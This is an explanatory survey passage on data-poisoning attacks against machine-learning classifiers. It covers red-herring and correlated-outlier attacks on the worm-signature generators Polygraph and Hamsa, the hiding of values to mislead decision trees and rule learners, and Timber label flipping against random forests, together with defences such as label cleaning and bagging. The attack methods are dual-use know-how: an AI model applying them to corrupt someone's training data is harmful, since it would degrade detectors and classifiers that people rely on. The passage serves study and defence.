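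Hamsa is harder to attack with dropped red herrings if the attacker can't predict how it chooses among equally good strings. Newsome and colleagues found that an attacker who can also get false samples into the training data can control the order in which Hamsa chooses spurious features, by putting some of them into more of the false samples than others. With $n$ false samples, the attacker can force up to $n$ rounds of retraining.

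### Making worms and ordinary traffic inseparable

Polygraph also has a naive Bayes learner, which combines evidence from many strings instead of requiring all of them. It scores each string by the ratio of its frequency in worm samples to its frequency in innocuous ones. The learner multiplies the scores of the strings in a message and blocks it if the product exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold to keep false alarms on innocuous training traffic below a chosen rate.

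Red herrings don't work against this learner. A planted string that never occurs in innocuous traffic doesn't change the threshold. It can only raise the scores of copies that contain it, and copies without it still score as high as before.

An inseparability attack instead uses strings that do occur in ordinary traffic, so that no threshold avoids both false alarms and misses. In one version, which Newsome and colleagues call the correlated outlier attack, the attacker picks $a$ strings that tend to occur together in a small share of ordinary messages, such as 5 per cent. Each worm copy contains a random fraction $\beta$ of them. An ordinary message with all $a$ strings can then score higher than the worm.

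If each string occurs in a share $q$ of innocuous messages and $q<\beta$, this happens when the strings that the worm really needs occur in at least a share

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{q}\right)^{-(1-\beta)a}$$

of innocuous messages. With ten strings, $\beta=0.3$ and $q=0.05$, this share is $6^{-7}$, or about 4 in a million. The calculation treats strings as independent, as the learner does. The author has to guess $q$ without seeing the training data, but the attack works for a wide range of values.

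Collecting more worm samples doesn't help, because the new samples have the same mixture of strings. The operator must either let every worm through or block the ordinary messages that contain the chosen strings. An attacker can also use this method to get one type of legitimate message blocked. For spam filters, Newsome and colleagues suggest filling spam with words that often occur together in job offers, so that a filter that learns to block the spam might also block a real job offer.

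The attack becomes easier if the worm's author can also add messages to either set of training data. Polygraph's designers had proposed using innocuous traffic recorded well before an attack, because the worm's author would not yet know which strings the worm needed. But spurious strings don't depend on the vulnerability the worm exploits, so the author can plant them in ordinary traffic before finding one.

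### False worms in the training data

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, studied a worm author who does put false positives into the training data. Each time the worm attacks a computer, it also sends that computer a fake message that looks suspicious but can't infect anything. Many systems for collecting worm samples would accept both. A decoy computer, for example, may treat everything it receives as suspicious.

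The fake messages exploit Polygraph's clustering method, which repeatedly merges the groups whose shared strings would raise the fewest false alarms. Each fake copies some random bytes from the worm that accompanies it but lacks the strings that every worm needs. In the experiments, a worm and its fake shared two random five-byte strings. Apart from strings that ordinary requests also contain, all worm copies shared only a single two-byte string. The longer strings are rarer in ordinary traffic, so Polygraph tends to pair each worm with its own fake. The resulting rules don't match the next copy of the worm.

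To mislead the Bayes learner, the attacker puts overlapping pieces of a string common in ordinary traffic, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", into the fakes. This string contains six overlapping nine-character pieces, and the learner counts each as separate evidence, so all six add to the score of an ordinary message that contains the whole string. In the most effective test, with one fake for each of ten worms, the highest threshold that caught every worm raised false alarms on 11.7 per cent of innocuous messages, and any higher threshold missed all the worms.

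They ran the attack repeatedly against all three Polygraph learners, using five worms and two pairs of common strings. The third learner, token subsequence, is a conjunction learner that also requires the strings to occur in a fixed order. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each learner failed to produce a useful rule. A Bayes rule counted as useless if it raised false alarms on more than 1 per cent of innocuous messages.

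| Learner | First pair, 1 fake per worm | First pair, 2 fakes | Second pair, 1 fake per worm | Second pair, 2 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3 | 88.9 | 65 | 95 |
| Token subsequence | 60.0 | 73.3 | 40 | 90 |
| Bayes | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| All three in the same run | 44.4 | 62.2 | 20 | 85 |

Polygraph's designers had reported that it could withstand at least 80 per cent noise in the suspicious traffic, but they tested it with ordinary noise. One deliberate fake per worm makes the noise level only 50 per cent, and at least one of the three learners still produced a useful rule in more than half of those runs. There were only 45 runs with the first pair of strings and 20 with the second. Polygraph's code was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from its description.

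### How many mistakes any learner must make

These attacks exploit details of Polygraph, but Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved lower bounds for every learner that extracts patterns in this way. The bounds are on the number of mistakes that an adversary can force before the learner finds the true rule. They used the mistake-bound model, in which the learner classifies messages one at a time, finding out the correct answer and updating its rule after each one.

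Suppose the true rule is a conjunction of $n$ necessary strings. For each one, the adversary creates decoys that look equally likely to belong in the rule. Each necessary string and its decoys form a reflecting set of size $r$, so there are $r^n$ possible rules.

For a single necessary string with eight candidates, the adversary sends a message containing four of them. If the learner blocks the message, the true string is one of the other four and the message was innocuous. If the learner lets it through, the true string is one of the four in the message and the message was a worm. Either way, the learner makes a mistake and four candidates remain, so the adversary can force three mistakes. The adversary can predict what a deterministic learner will do and choose the true string in advance, so all the labels are correct. Repeating this for each necessary string forces $n\log_2 r$ mistakes.

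The learner makes many more mistakes if it may make only one type of error. The table gives the bounds from Venkataraman and colleagues, with an example of two necessary strings and 200 decoys for each.

| Learner | Mistakes an adversary can force | Two strings, 400 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, either error allowed | $n\log_2 r$ | About 15 |
| Randomised, either error allowed | $\tfrac12 n\log_2 r$ on average | About 8 |
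| No false alarms allowed | $n(r-1)$ | 400 |
| No missed worms allowed | $r^n-1$ | 40,400 |

To avoid ever raising a false alarm, a learner must require each candidate string until it sees a worm that lacks that string. Polygraph's conjunction learner works this way, and the dropped red herring attack forces it to make exactly the 400 mistakes shown in the table. If a learner must instead never miss a worm, it has to block every combination of strings that could be the true rule, and an innocuous message may rule out only one combination.

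Allowing both kinds of error can therefore greatly shorten the attack. Winnow, an algorithm that adjusts a weight for each string after each mistake, makes on the order of $n(\log r+\log n)$ mistakes, or about 17 in the example, ignoring constants. In the worm model above, 17 missed samples would mean that less than 2 per cent of machines were infected. But some of Winnow's mistakes would be false alarms, which would block legitimate traffic.

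The bounds hold even when every label is correct and the learner can use rules of any form. They assume that the adversary can find enough convincing decoys for each necessary string. They also assume that the learner must identify the true rule exactly, whereas a working filter only has to separate worms from the messages that normally occur.

For this easier problem, Venkataraman and colleagues measure the largest fraction $d$ of the necessary strings that appear together in normal traffic. For learners that add up weighted features, the lower bound on mistakes falls to $\log_{1/d} r$. If there are ten necessary strings, at most five occur together and $r=201$, the adversary is guaranteed to force only about 8 mistakes, compared with about 77 under the general bound. If no two strings occur together, the guarantee falls to about 2. Pattern extraction may therefore work against worms that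 look very different from normal traffic, provided few training labels are wrong.

The learner makes a finite number of mistakes only because the true rule stays fixed while it keeps learning from its errors. An attacker who finds a new flaw can start again with a new set of necessary strings.

### Three ways to resist red herrings

Reliable labels stop the attack with fake worms. Newsome and colleagues recommend dynamic taint analysis, which follows data from the network through a running program and detects whether it takes control of the program. A fake message doesn't, so it never enters the training data as a worm. Perdisci and colleagues left such methods out of their study because the methods run on individual computers and, in the researchers' view, cover only worms that attack applications, not operating systems. Reliable labels don't help against red herrings, because the misleading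 samples are real worms. Removing outliers from the training data should also fail, because every worm sample has the planted strings.

A defender can also train on malicious samples that the attacker didn't write, which could be very effective for a conjunction learner. If the defender wrote a working exploit for the same flaw, it would contain the necessary strings and almost none of the attacker's red herrings. Adding that one sample to the training data would immediately remove nearly all the red herrings from the learned rule. But the defender would first have to understand the flaw, which takes time that automatic rule learning was meant to save.

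The most direct defence is to check what each feature does. Some systems run the vulnerable program and record which parts of a message cause the exploit to succeed. They ignore strings that don't affect the outcome, so the author can't mislead them just by adding padding. They can also learn conditions that a list of strings can't express, such as the minimum length of a field that overflows a buffer. However, they have to run the vulnerable software, whereas a pattern extractor only has to monitor traffic at a network gateway.

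Researchers have also tried to improve pattern extraction itself. *ERASER*, a thesis on worm signatures, describes an extractor designed to resist both red herrings and correlated outliers. A more recent theoretical paper, *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026), lets the learner decline to answer instead of choosing one of the two labels. Under certain conditions, the paper bounds the worst-case number of mistakes and the average number of abstentions that count against the learner. A worm filter could abstain on doubtful messages and send them to a slower but more reliable check.

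### From worm signatures to later attacks and learners

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, counts the work of Newsome and colleagues among the earliest poisoning attacks. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes red herrings as a forerunner of clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker does not control the labels. Red herrings also resemble modern backdoors, except that the classifier errs when the planted pattern is missing rather than present.

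Later research has focused on other models. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, mostly covers computer vision. There appears to be no published test of red herrings against RIPPER or ordered rule lists, so their vulnerability must be inferred from how they learn.

RIPPER resembles Hamsa more than Polygraph's conjunction learner, since it stops adding tests once the rule covers no negative examples. This keeps rules short but may leave out the genuine features. Suppose 100 worm samples all contain a necessary string u and a planted string x, and 5 of 10,000 innocuous messages also contain u by chance. Because x separates the classes perfectly, it has higher information gain than u, so RIPPER tests x first and stops. Pruning doesn't help, because x is just as reliable on the pruning examples. The resulting rule, "if x, then worm", misses every copy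 of the worm without x, even though those copies still contain u.

After the next retraining, RIPPER could learn a rule based on u from the copies it had missed. But if the author had planted 400 strings, those copies could still contain 399 of them, each of which would separate the classes perfectly. The author could repeat the attack up to 400 times if RIPPER broke ties among the strings predictably. If RIPPER chose at random, the author would have to drop many strings at once to be likely to evade each new rule, and would run out of strings much sooner.

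A decision tree trained on the same messages would put x at its root for the same reason and might never test u. An attacker can also keep a genuine feature out of a tree or a rule by hiding its values during training.

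## Hiding values from trees and rule learners

An attacker who cannot change a value or a label may still be able to withhold one. For example, if every sensor signs its readings cryptographically, a data supplier without the keys cannot forge a reading but can leave some entries blank. Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) call this threat adversarial missingness in *Deception by Omission*. The remaining values are true, and the blanks look like ordinary gaps. The damage to a tree or a rule list depends on how the learner treats blanks.

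### What learners do with a missing value

CART handles missing values with surrogate splits. It chooses each split using the records that have the tested value, then searches the other features for splits that divide those records in nearly the same way. According to *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019), a record without the tested value follows the best surrogate, or the second best if it lacks that feature too, and so on. If no surrogate does better than sending all the remaining records to the more populated side, CART sends them there. Surrogates suit single trees better than forests, because a forest considers only a random selection of features at each node, and *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors* (2017) notes that these may include no reasonable surrogate.

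C4.5 instead divides an incomplete record between the branches. If 60 per cent of records with known values go left, it sends the incomplete record left with weight 0.6 and right with weight 0.4. An incomplete input can therefore reach several leaves at prediction time, and the tree averages their predictions using these weights, as *Trinary Decision Trees for handling missing data* (2023) describes.

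XGBoost learns a default direction for missing values at each node. It computes the gain of a split with all the missing values on the left, then with all of them on the right, and keeps the direction with the higher gain. *DP-XGBoost* (2021) describes this briefly. An older method for single trees, called MIA, also sends missing values to whichever side gives the lower training loss.

Rule lists handle missing values more simply. Cohen designed RIPPER so that any test on a missing value fails, which sends the record on towards the default class.

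### Reversing a default direction

In this invented example, a learner scores splits by entropy. A node separates 20 benign records on the left from 20 malicious ones on the right. Four more records lack the tested value, and three of them are malicious. Sending these four to the right leaves the left side pure and puts one benign record among 23 malicious ones, for a weighted entropy of 0.136. Sending them left gives 0.296. The learner chooses the lower entropy, so it sends missing values right and classifies them as malicious.

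The attacker now hides the tested value in some of the 20 benign records.

| Benign values hidden | Entropy, missing values right | Entropy, missing values left | Direction chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.136 | 0.296 | Right |
| 1 | 0.229 | 0.296 | Right |
| 2 | 0.305 | 0.296 | Left |
| 3 | 0.371 | 0.296 | Left |

The impurity from sending records with missing values left stays the same, because the benign records return to the side they came from. Each one would raise the impurity if sent right. Hiding two values is enough to reverse where the node sends records with missing values, and hiding a third widens the margin. The node then classifies every malicious record without the value as benign, even though the attacker has changed no labels.

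XGBoost scores splits by the gradients of its loss instead of entropy. In a first tree that starts every record at a probability of 0.5, with a regularisation constant of 1, the direction still reverses at two hidden values.

If the threshold doesn't change, the node classifies every complete record as before. Errors on the 44 training records rise only from one to three. The attacker exploits this by leaving the value out of malicious inputs, so the missing value works like the trigger in a backdoor attack.

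The attack needs the fewest changes when the original data have no missing values. If all 40 records had the value, hiding it in a single benign record would make the tree send missing values left, since that direction keeps both sides pure. Every future input without the value would then go left too, and the tree would still make no training errors.

### The same data under CART and C4.5

An attacker who wants the same result from CART may have to hide different values, and so needs to know how the learner handles missing ones. Suppose the node has no useful surrogate, so CART sends missing values to the side with more known records. Hiding three benign values leaves 17 known records on the left and 20 on the right, so missing values go right, but the attacker wants them to go left. Hiding one malicious value instead leaves 20 on the left and 19 on the right, so missing values go left.

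C4.5's fractional records resist this attack in a tree with one split. Let $w$ be the share of records with a known value that go left. The left leaf receives a share $w$ of every incomplete record, and its prediction has weight $w$ for an incomplete input. These weights cancel when the tree combines the two leaves, so the estimated probability that the input is malicious is the share of malicious records in the whole node, $23/44$ or 52 per cent. Hiding more values doesn't change this estimate. In a deeper tree the weights may not cancel, because the hidden values also affect the splits further down.

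Hidden values can still change which feature C4.5 tests. C4.5 computes a feature's gain from the records where that feature's value is known, then multiplies the gain by those records' share of the total. In the earlier 100-record illustration, the gains were 0.443 for feature A and 0.390 for feature B. If the attacker hides A in seven of the 44 positive records with A = 1, A's discounted gain falls to 0.385, and a learner that ranks features by this gain splits on B. This changes the same 20 predictions as the two label flips did. Here the attacker makes seven changes instead of two, but leaves no false label for an auditor to find.

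### Keeping a feature out of a rule

Sequential covering has a similar weakness, because a rule stops growing once it separates the training examples. Suppose a rule learner is trained on 100 fraudulent and 900 legitimate payments. All 100 frauds came from accounts whose password had changed that day, and 95 went to a foreign payee. No legitimate payment has either feature. The learner picks the test that covers more frauds, so it produces the single rule "if the password changed that day, then fraud".

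The attacker hides the password field in six frauds: the five with domestic payees and one other. The password test now succeeds on 94 frauds and the payee test on 95, so the learner chooses the payee test. That test covers no legitimate payments, so the rule is complete. The learner removes the 95 frauds it covers and turns to the remaining five. Their password fields are blank, so any test on that field fails. Unless these five share some other feature, no rule covers them and they are assigned the default class, "legitimate".

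The attacker can then send all future fraudulent payments to domestic payees, and the classifier will accept them even when the password field shows a change that day. As in a red herring attack, the learned rule requires a feature that the attacker can leave out, but here the attacker did not plant the feature. Against RIPPER, which grows each rule on a random part of the examples, the attacker would need a wider margin than 95 to 94.

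The conjunction learner makes the opposite error. Hiding a necessary feature in one positive example removes that feature from the rule, so the rule covers more inputs and may produce more false positives.

In a rule list, poisoning cannot change what happens to an input with a missing value, because a failed test always sends the input to the next rule or the default class. But if the attacker wants the default class, withholding a tested value at prediction time may be enough. This is a form of evasion. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) studies the problem of people removing feature values to get a positive decision, and describes an ensemble that protects against it.

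### Choosing which values to hide

Koyuncu and colleagues first used adversarial missingness against programs that infer cause and effect from data. One of their methods adapts rejection sampling, which turns a sample from one distribution into a sample from another by discarding part of it. Suppose two binary features agree in 80 of 100 records, with both present in 40 and neither in 40, and the other 20 records are split evenly between the two mixed combinations. An attacker who shows both values in all 20 mixed records, but in only a quarter of the other 80, leaves ten visible examples of each combination. A modeller who assumes that the hidden values resemble the visible ones will then wrongly conclude that the features are unrelated.

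This simplified version hides the values in 60 of the 100 records, and a modeller might reject data with so many missing values. Koyuncu and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to choose which values to hide, balancing the attack's success against the number of hidden values.

In *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks*, Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2026) extended the method to ordinary regression and classification. Their algorithm starts with a probability of hiding each value, simulates how the victim will handle the gaps and train a model, and adjusts the probabilities to bring that model closer to the attacker's goal. It uses gradients to make these adjustments, so it can't directly target a tree.

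The main experiments used linear and logistic regression on four datasets. The attacker hid values of one important feature to make it look irrelevant, with a p-value above 0.05. The victim either discarded incomplete records, filled each gap with the feature's mean, or used MICE, which predicts missing values from the other features. When the attacker had planned for the victim's method, the attack always succeeded, usually by hiding between 4.5 and 18.1 per cent of the feature's values, though one case needed 40.2 per cent. Hiding the same share at random never worked. MICE was the hardest to attack but still failed on two datasets.

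### Evidence from forests and trees

One experiment by Koyuncu and colleagues included a causal forest, which estimates the effect of a treatment rather than predicting a class. Here the treatment was being the heavier of two twins, and the outcome was infant mortality. The true effect was −1.61 percentage points. The attacker wanted an estimate of +10 and hid values of two features, the length of the pregnancy and the mother's weight gain. The table shows the estimates when the victim filled in the missing values with means.

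| Share of records the attacker could change | Linear model | Causal forest | Causal forest, values hidden at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.86 | 7.65 | −1.44 |
| 75% | 10.1 | 3.32 | −1.45 |
| 50% | 6.29 | 3.01 | −1.3 |
| 25% | 2.26 | 1.54 | −1.25 |

With access to every record, the attacker hid only 7.2 per cent of the values in the two features. The algorithm planned the attack against a logistic model, but it also caused errors in the forest, so such an attack can carry over to trees. The estimate also rose when the forest handled missing values with MIA instead of filling them in. This is the closest published evidence for the default-direction attack, but it doesn't show how often a tree classifier would assign the wrong class.

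Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested tree classifiers in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*. Their program, SAVAGE, searches for a simple description of the records whose values should be hidden. It starts with descriptions that use a single feature, retrains the classifier on each resulting version of the data, and adds features to the most damaging descriptions. The search needs no gradients, so it works on trees.

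The descriptions can include the label, which makes them much more harmful. On a diabetes dataset, SAVAGE hid values for diabetic patients with at most two pregnancies and no family history of the disease. The classifier's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.81 with a budget of 10 per cent of the records, and to 0.36 with 30 per cent. With patterns that other researchers had written by hand, the scores were 0.88 and 0.87. Zhu and colleagues do not say which kind of classifier produced these scores.

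Zhu and colleagues compared decision trees, random forests and neural networks on data about income and employee resignations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive record above a random negative one. With 30 per cent of the income data corrupted, the AUC of decision trees varied over a range of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for random forests and 0.3 for neural networks. These ranges measure the spread of the results, not how much the attack reduced AUC. Random forests also had consistently higher AUC as corruption increased, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that single trees are more susceptible.

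In these tests, the data went through imputation (filling in the gaps) or automated cleaning before training. The results therefore provide little evidence about tree classifiers that handle missing values through surrogate splits, fractional records or learned default directions. The tests didn't include a rule learner, so the payment example is based only on how sequential covering works.

### Why filling the gaps may not help

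Imputation can recreate the default-direction problem. If a feature takes only the values 0 and 1 and the user fills each gap with the mean, every missing value becomes the same number between them, such as 0.6. The learning algorithm can put a threshold just below or just above 0.6, which sends all the filled-in records to one side or the other. It picks the threshold with the better score, just as XGBoost picks a default direction, so the attack in the illustration works in the same way.

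Filling gaps with the median avoids this problem but creates another. If 51 records have a 1 and 49 have a 0, hiding three of the 1s changes the median from 1 to 0, so every gap gets a 0. The preprint of *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) reports that median imputation did worse than mean imputation in every test on logistic regression, and attributes this to the median's sensitivity to a few hidden values.

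For trees, *Quality control, data cleaning, imputation* (2021) recommends multiple imputation, which fills in the missing values in several plausible ways, trains on each version and combines the results. This uses more of the information in the other features than surrogate splits do. But any imputation method that infers missing values from visible ones can go wrong if an attacker chose which values to hide.

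If the learner discards incomplete records, an attacker can delete a whole record by hiding one value. *Broadly applicable targeted data sample omission attacks* reports that leaving out selected records can make a learner misclassify a chosen input, with a success rate above 80 per cent on a low budget. The learners tested included decision trees. Proofs that cover missing records apply here if the number of discarded records is within the budget they assume.

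Defences that look for harmful training records had mixed results. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, tried two methods that score each record against clean validation data and discard the lowest-scoring ones. On housing data, one of them made the hidden feature significant again after discarding 30 per cent of the records. On wine data, the other failed to do so even after discarding half. Both tests used linear or logistic models.

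Unusual patterns of missing values are also weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary gaps are rarely random. Zhu and colleagues examined more than 1,100 incomplete columns in public census tables and found that, in 91 per cent of them, the other features predicted which values were missing with an F1 score above 0.9. Few researchers look into the causes; *To impute or not to impute* (2025) cites a review in which only 7 of the 96 papers that reported missing data gave possible reasons for it.

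A user of XGBoost can at least count how many incomplete training records determined each split's default direction. If a direction depends on only a few, the user could send inputs missing the feature tested at that split to a person for review.

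## Experiments with attacks designed for decision trees

Two flips were enough to change the root of the 100-record tree described earlier, because its two best features were nearly tied. An attacker who wants to lower the accuracy of a whole forest may need hundreds of flips, chosen from thousands of records. Calzavara and colleagues wrote a program for this called Timber and presented it at an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning in 2025. They describe it as the first white-box poisoning attack designed for decision trees.

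### Why the search is slow

Attacks on smooth models use calculus to find damaging training data. If an attacker slightly changes one training record of a logistic regression, the fitted weights change slightly, and a formula gives the resulting change in error. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the record in the direction that raises the error fastest.

Gradient-based poisoning doesn't work on a decision tree because the slope of the error is zero almost everywhere, which leaves the attacker no direction to follow. A slight change to a record usually leaves every split and every leaf's majority class as they were, so the error stays the same. When further changes make a different split score best, many predictions change at once.

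The attacker therefore has to try flips and retrain. There are too many combinations of flips to try them all, just as there were too many possible datasets for Antidote to retrain on each. Greedy label flipping is more practical. In each round, the attacker flips one label, trains a new tree, measures its accuracy and restores the label, then repeats this for every other record. The attacker then makes the most damaging flip permanent and begins another round.

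With $n$ records and a budget of $k$ flips, this requires training $n\times k$ trees. That is acceptable for small datasets, but 5,000 records and 500 flips would require 2.5 million trees. The attacker can save time by accepting the first flip that lowers accuracy. If that meant trying a tenth of the records in each round, the same attack would still require 250,000 trees.

### Retraining only what a flip can change

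Timber makes the same choices as greedy label flipping but does less retraining. Flipping one label rarely changes the best split near the root, so most of the new tree is identical to the old one. Timber identifies in advance which part could differ.

At each node, it compares the best split with every rival to find the stable records, whose labels could be flipped without changing the node's best split. In the 11-record example from earlier, flipping a positive record on the left lowered the best split's gain from 0.165 to 0.05. Suppose a rival split sends 3 positive and 4 negative records to the left and 3 positive and 1 negative to the right, for a gain of 0.072. Whether the rival overtakes the best split after the flip depends on which side of the rival the flipped record is on.

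- On the rival's left, the flip raises the rival's gain to 0.150. The rival becomes the best split, so the record is not stable.
- On the rival's right, the flip lowers the rival's gain to 0.003. The best split keeps its place, so the record is stable unless some other rival overtakes.

The result is the same for all records that have the same label and fall on the same sides of both splits, so Timber doesn't need to test records individually. The learner already computes the gain of each candidate split. Timber uses the counts to compute at most four more gains per split, one for each kind of flip, without reading the data again.

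A round of the attack has four steps.

1. Train a tree and mark the stable records at every node.
2. For each record the attacker could flip, follow its path from the root to the first node where it is not stable. Flip the label and retrain only the subtree that starts there. If the record is stable at every split on its path, retrain only the leaf.
3. Measure the accuracy of each resulting tree.
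4. Make the most damaging flip permanent and train a new tree for the next round.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 training records, and flipping one of them leaves the root's split unchanged but alters the best split of a child node that holds 400. Timber then needs to retrain only the subtree at that child. In the worst case, the time to grow a tree on $n$ records rises with $n^2\log n$, so retraining the subtree takes about 14 per cent as long as retraining the whole tree. If the flip changed the root's split, Timber would have to rebuild the whole tree.

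### What one flip at a time can miss

A greedy attacker can miss label flips that do harm only in combination. In the 100-record example, suppose the learner is limited to one split and keeps feature A when A and B tie. Flipping any one of the 51 positive labels changes no predictions, so the attacker rates them all equally in the first round. Changing the root requires flipping the labels of two of the six positive records with A = 1 and B = 0. The attacker finds the second of these flips only if its first choice happened to be one of the six.

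The attack used by Calzavara and colleagues is greedy, but it partly allows for later rounds. When no flip lowers accuracy, the attacker makes the flip that raises accuracy least, because the changed model may be easier to damage in the next round. The results still show only that at least this much damage is possible, and a better combination of the same number of flips might do more.

### Early stopping and forests

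The faster version of the attack, TES (Timber with early stopping), scores each record by the share of the training data held by the first node where the record is not stable. In the example with 1,000 records, the score is 0.4. TES tries the records with the lowest scores first, because their subtrees take the least computation to retrain, and accepts the first flip that lowers accuracy.

The attack extends easily to random forests, whose trees are trained independently. Timber marks the stable records in every tree, retrains the affected subtree in each, and measures the accuracy of the whole forest. A record's score is the average of its scores in the individual trees. If the attacker can retrain all the trees in parallel, the maximum is a better measure, because the slowest tree determines how long the step takes.

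This shortcut doesn't work for gradient boosting, because its trees are trained in sequence. A flip that alters a small part of the first tree also changes the training targets for the second, and so on, so the attacker might have to retrain hundreds of trees to test one flip. Calzavara and colleagues left boosting to future work.

### The damage to four forests

They tested the attack on four public datasets: Musk2 (6,598 records with 166 features), Wine (6,497 with 11), Spambase (4,601 with 57) and Breast-Cancer (569 with 30). For each, they kept a fifth of the records for testing and searched for the best forest with 2 to 15 trees and a depth of 2 to 25. The chosen forests had between 7 and 15 trees. They trained without bootstrap sampling, so every tree learned from all the training records, including the flipped ones.

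The attacker flipped between 1 and 10 per cent of the training labels, all from positive to negative. The table shows the results at 10 per cent. The second column, calculated from the class sizes, is the share of positive training records that the attacker relabelled.

| Dataset | Positive labels flipped | F1, clean | F1, Timber | F1, TES | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, Timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
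| Musk2 | 67% | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Wine | 40% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Spambase | 26% | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Breast-Cancer | 16% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

A budget of 10 per cent can change most of the labels in a small class if every flip falls on that class. Only 15 per cent of the Musk2 records are positive, so the attacker relabelled two thirds of them. The F1 score and accuracy imply that the poisoned forest found only about a quarter of the positive test records. Its accuracy was still 88 per cent, because most records are negative and it classified nearly all of those correctly.

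The Breast-Cancer result may be the more impressive one. The figures imply that the positive class is the larger one there, so the attacker relabelled only about one positive record in six. This still cut accuracy by 25 percentage points on a dataset where a single split achieves an F1 score of 0.95.

For comparison, Calzavara and colleagues ran two black-box attacks that choose all their flips in one round without training a tree. Entropy ranks records by an entropy-based score, while K-Medoids divides them into two clusters and chooses by distance. Both finish within seconds but consistently did less damage than the white-box attacks, though the gap was not always large. On Musk2, Entropy reduced the F1 score to 0.49. Much of the damage there therefore came from the number of flips, and choosing them with knowledge of the forest lowered the score by a further 0.10 to 0.15. Calzavara and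 colleagues left out random flips because these did so little harm at the same budgets.

### Why the faster attack sometimes does more damage

TES considers fewer flips than Timber and did less damage on three datasets. It did more damage on Musk2, which is possible because choosing the most damaging flip in each round doesn't always produce the most damaging set of flips.

TES also did better than ordinary greedy flipping with early stopping on three of the four datasets, and was only one point worse on Spambase. The two methods use the same stopping rule but try the records in a different order. Calzavara and colleagues suggest, but did not separately test, that the order explains the difference, because flips that affect small subtrees cause more local changes and so produce consistent losses. This fits the earlier calculations, in which one flip could change a split deep in a tree but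 not one near the root.

Timber's main advantage over greedy flipping is speed. The times below are for poisoning 10 per cent of the training data with 16 parallel threads.

| Dataset | Greedy | Timber | Greedy with early stopping | TES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | Over 10 hours | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
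| Breast-Cancer | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

How much time Timber saves depends on where the unstable nodes are. On Musk2 and Spambase, more than 60 per cent of records had an average score below 0.5 during the TES attack, so testing a flip usually meant retraining on less than half the data. On Wine, fewer than 30 per cent of records scored below 0.5. Breast-Cancer is so small that marking the stable records took more time than it saved.

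### Cleaning labels with nearest neighbours

Calzavara and colleagues then applied two defences to the poisoned data. The first, which Paudice and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares each training record with its nearest neighbours, the records with the most similar features. If more than a chosen share of the neighbours have the same label, the defence gives the record that label. The defender can repeat the process several times.

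This defence works best on isolated false labels. Suppose the defender uses eight neighbours and requires more than 75 per cent of them to agree, which means at least seven. The defence then corrects a single flipped record surrounded by correctly labelled ones. But if the attacker flips three records that are all among one another's eight nearest neighbours, each has at least two neighbours with false labels. At most six can have the true label, so all three false labels remain.

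With a threshold of 60 per cent, five of a record's eight neighbours are enough to change its label, so the defence would repair all three records if their other neighbours were correct. It would also erase a genuine group of three exceptions, because six of each record's eight neighbours have the other label. Label cleaning therefore has the same drawback as pruning and large leaves.

The result also depends on how the defender measures similarity. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied a backdoor attack on image classifiers that changes only labels. They ran the same nearest-neighbour check on two sets of features and measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. It did so 54.6 per cent of the time with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, hardly better than guessing,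 and 96.7 per cent of the time with features from a network that had never seen those labels.

A defender with tabular data can compare the recorded features directly, so false labels can't distort the distances. However, those distances also count features unrelated to the class, which a tree can ignore. With 166 features, as in Musk2, two records may be close neighbours because they have similar values for the unrelated ones.

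Dey and Islam also found that a check that ranks false labels more accurately does not always produce a safer model after retraining. Calzavara and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining the forests and measuring their F1 scores.

### What the defences left behind

The second defence was the hashed bagging described earlier, which trains many classifiers on small samples and combines their votes. Calzavara and colleagues used between 5 and 40 forests, each trained on 2.5 to 20 per cent of the data. For both defences, they chose the settings with the highest F1 score on validation data, to give the defender the best chance. The table shows the F1 score after each defence and, in brackets, how far it remains below the clean forest's score.

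| Dataset | Timber, cleaned labels | Timber, bagging | TES, cleaned labels | TES, bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.55 (0.33) | 0.50 (0.38) | 0.56 (0.32) | 0.48 (0.40) |
| Wine | 0.81 (0.17) | 0.80 (0.18) | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.84 (0.14) |
| Spambase | 0.78 (0.14) | 0.86 (0.06) | 0.78 (0.14) | 0.81 (0.11) |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.94 (0.03) | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.93 (0.04) | 0.95 (0.02) |

Both defences helped in every case, raising the F1 score by 0.15 on average. The remaining loss averaged 0.17 with cleaned labels and 0.16 with bagging. The score recovered almost completely on Breast-Cancer, probably because its classes are easy to separate, and least on Musk2. Two thirds of Musk2's positive records had been relabelled, so a positive record's neighbours often had false labels too, and the samples used for bagging contained, on average, more mislabelled positive records than correctly labelled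 ones.

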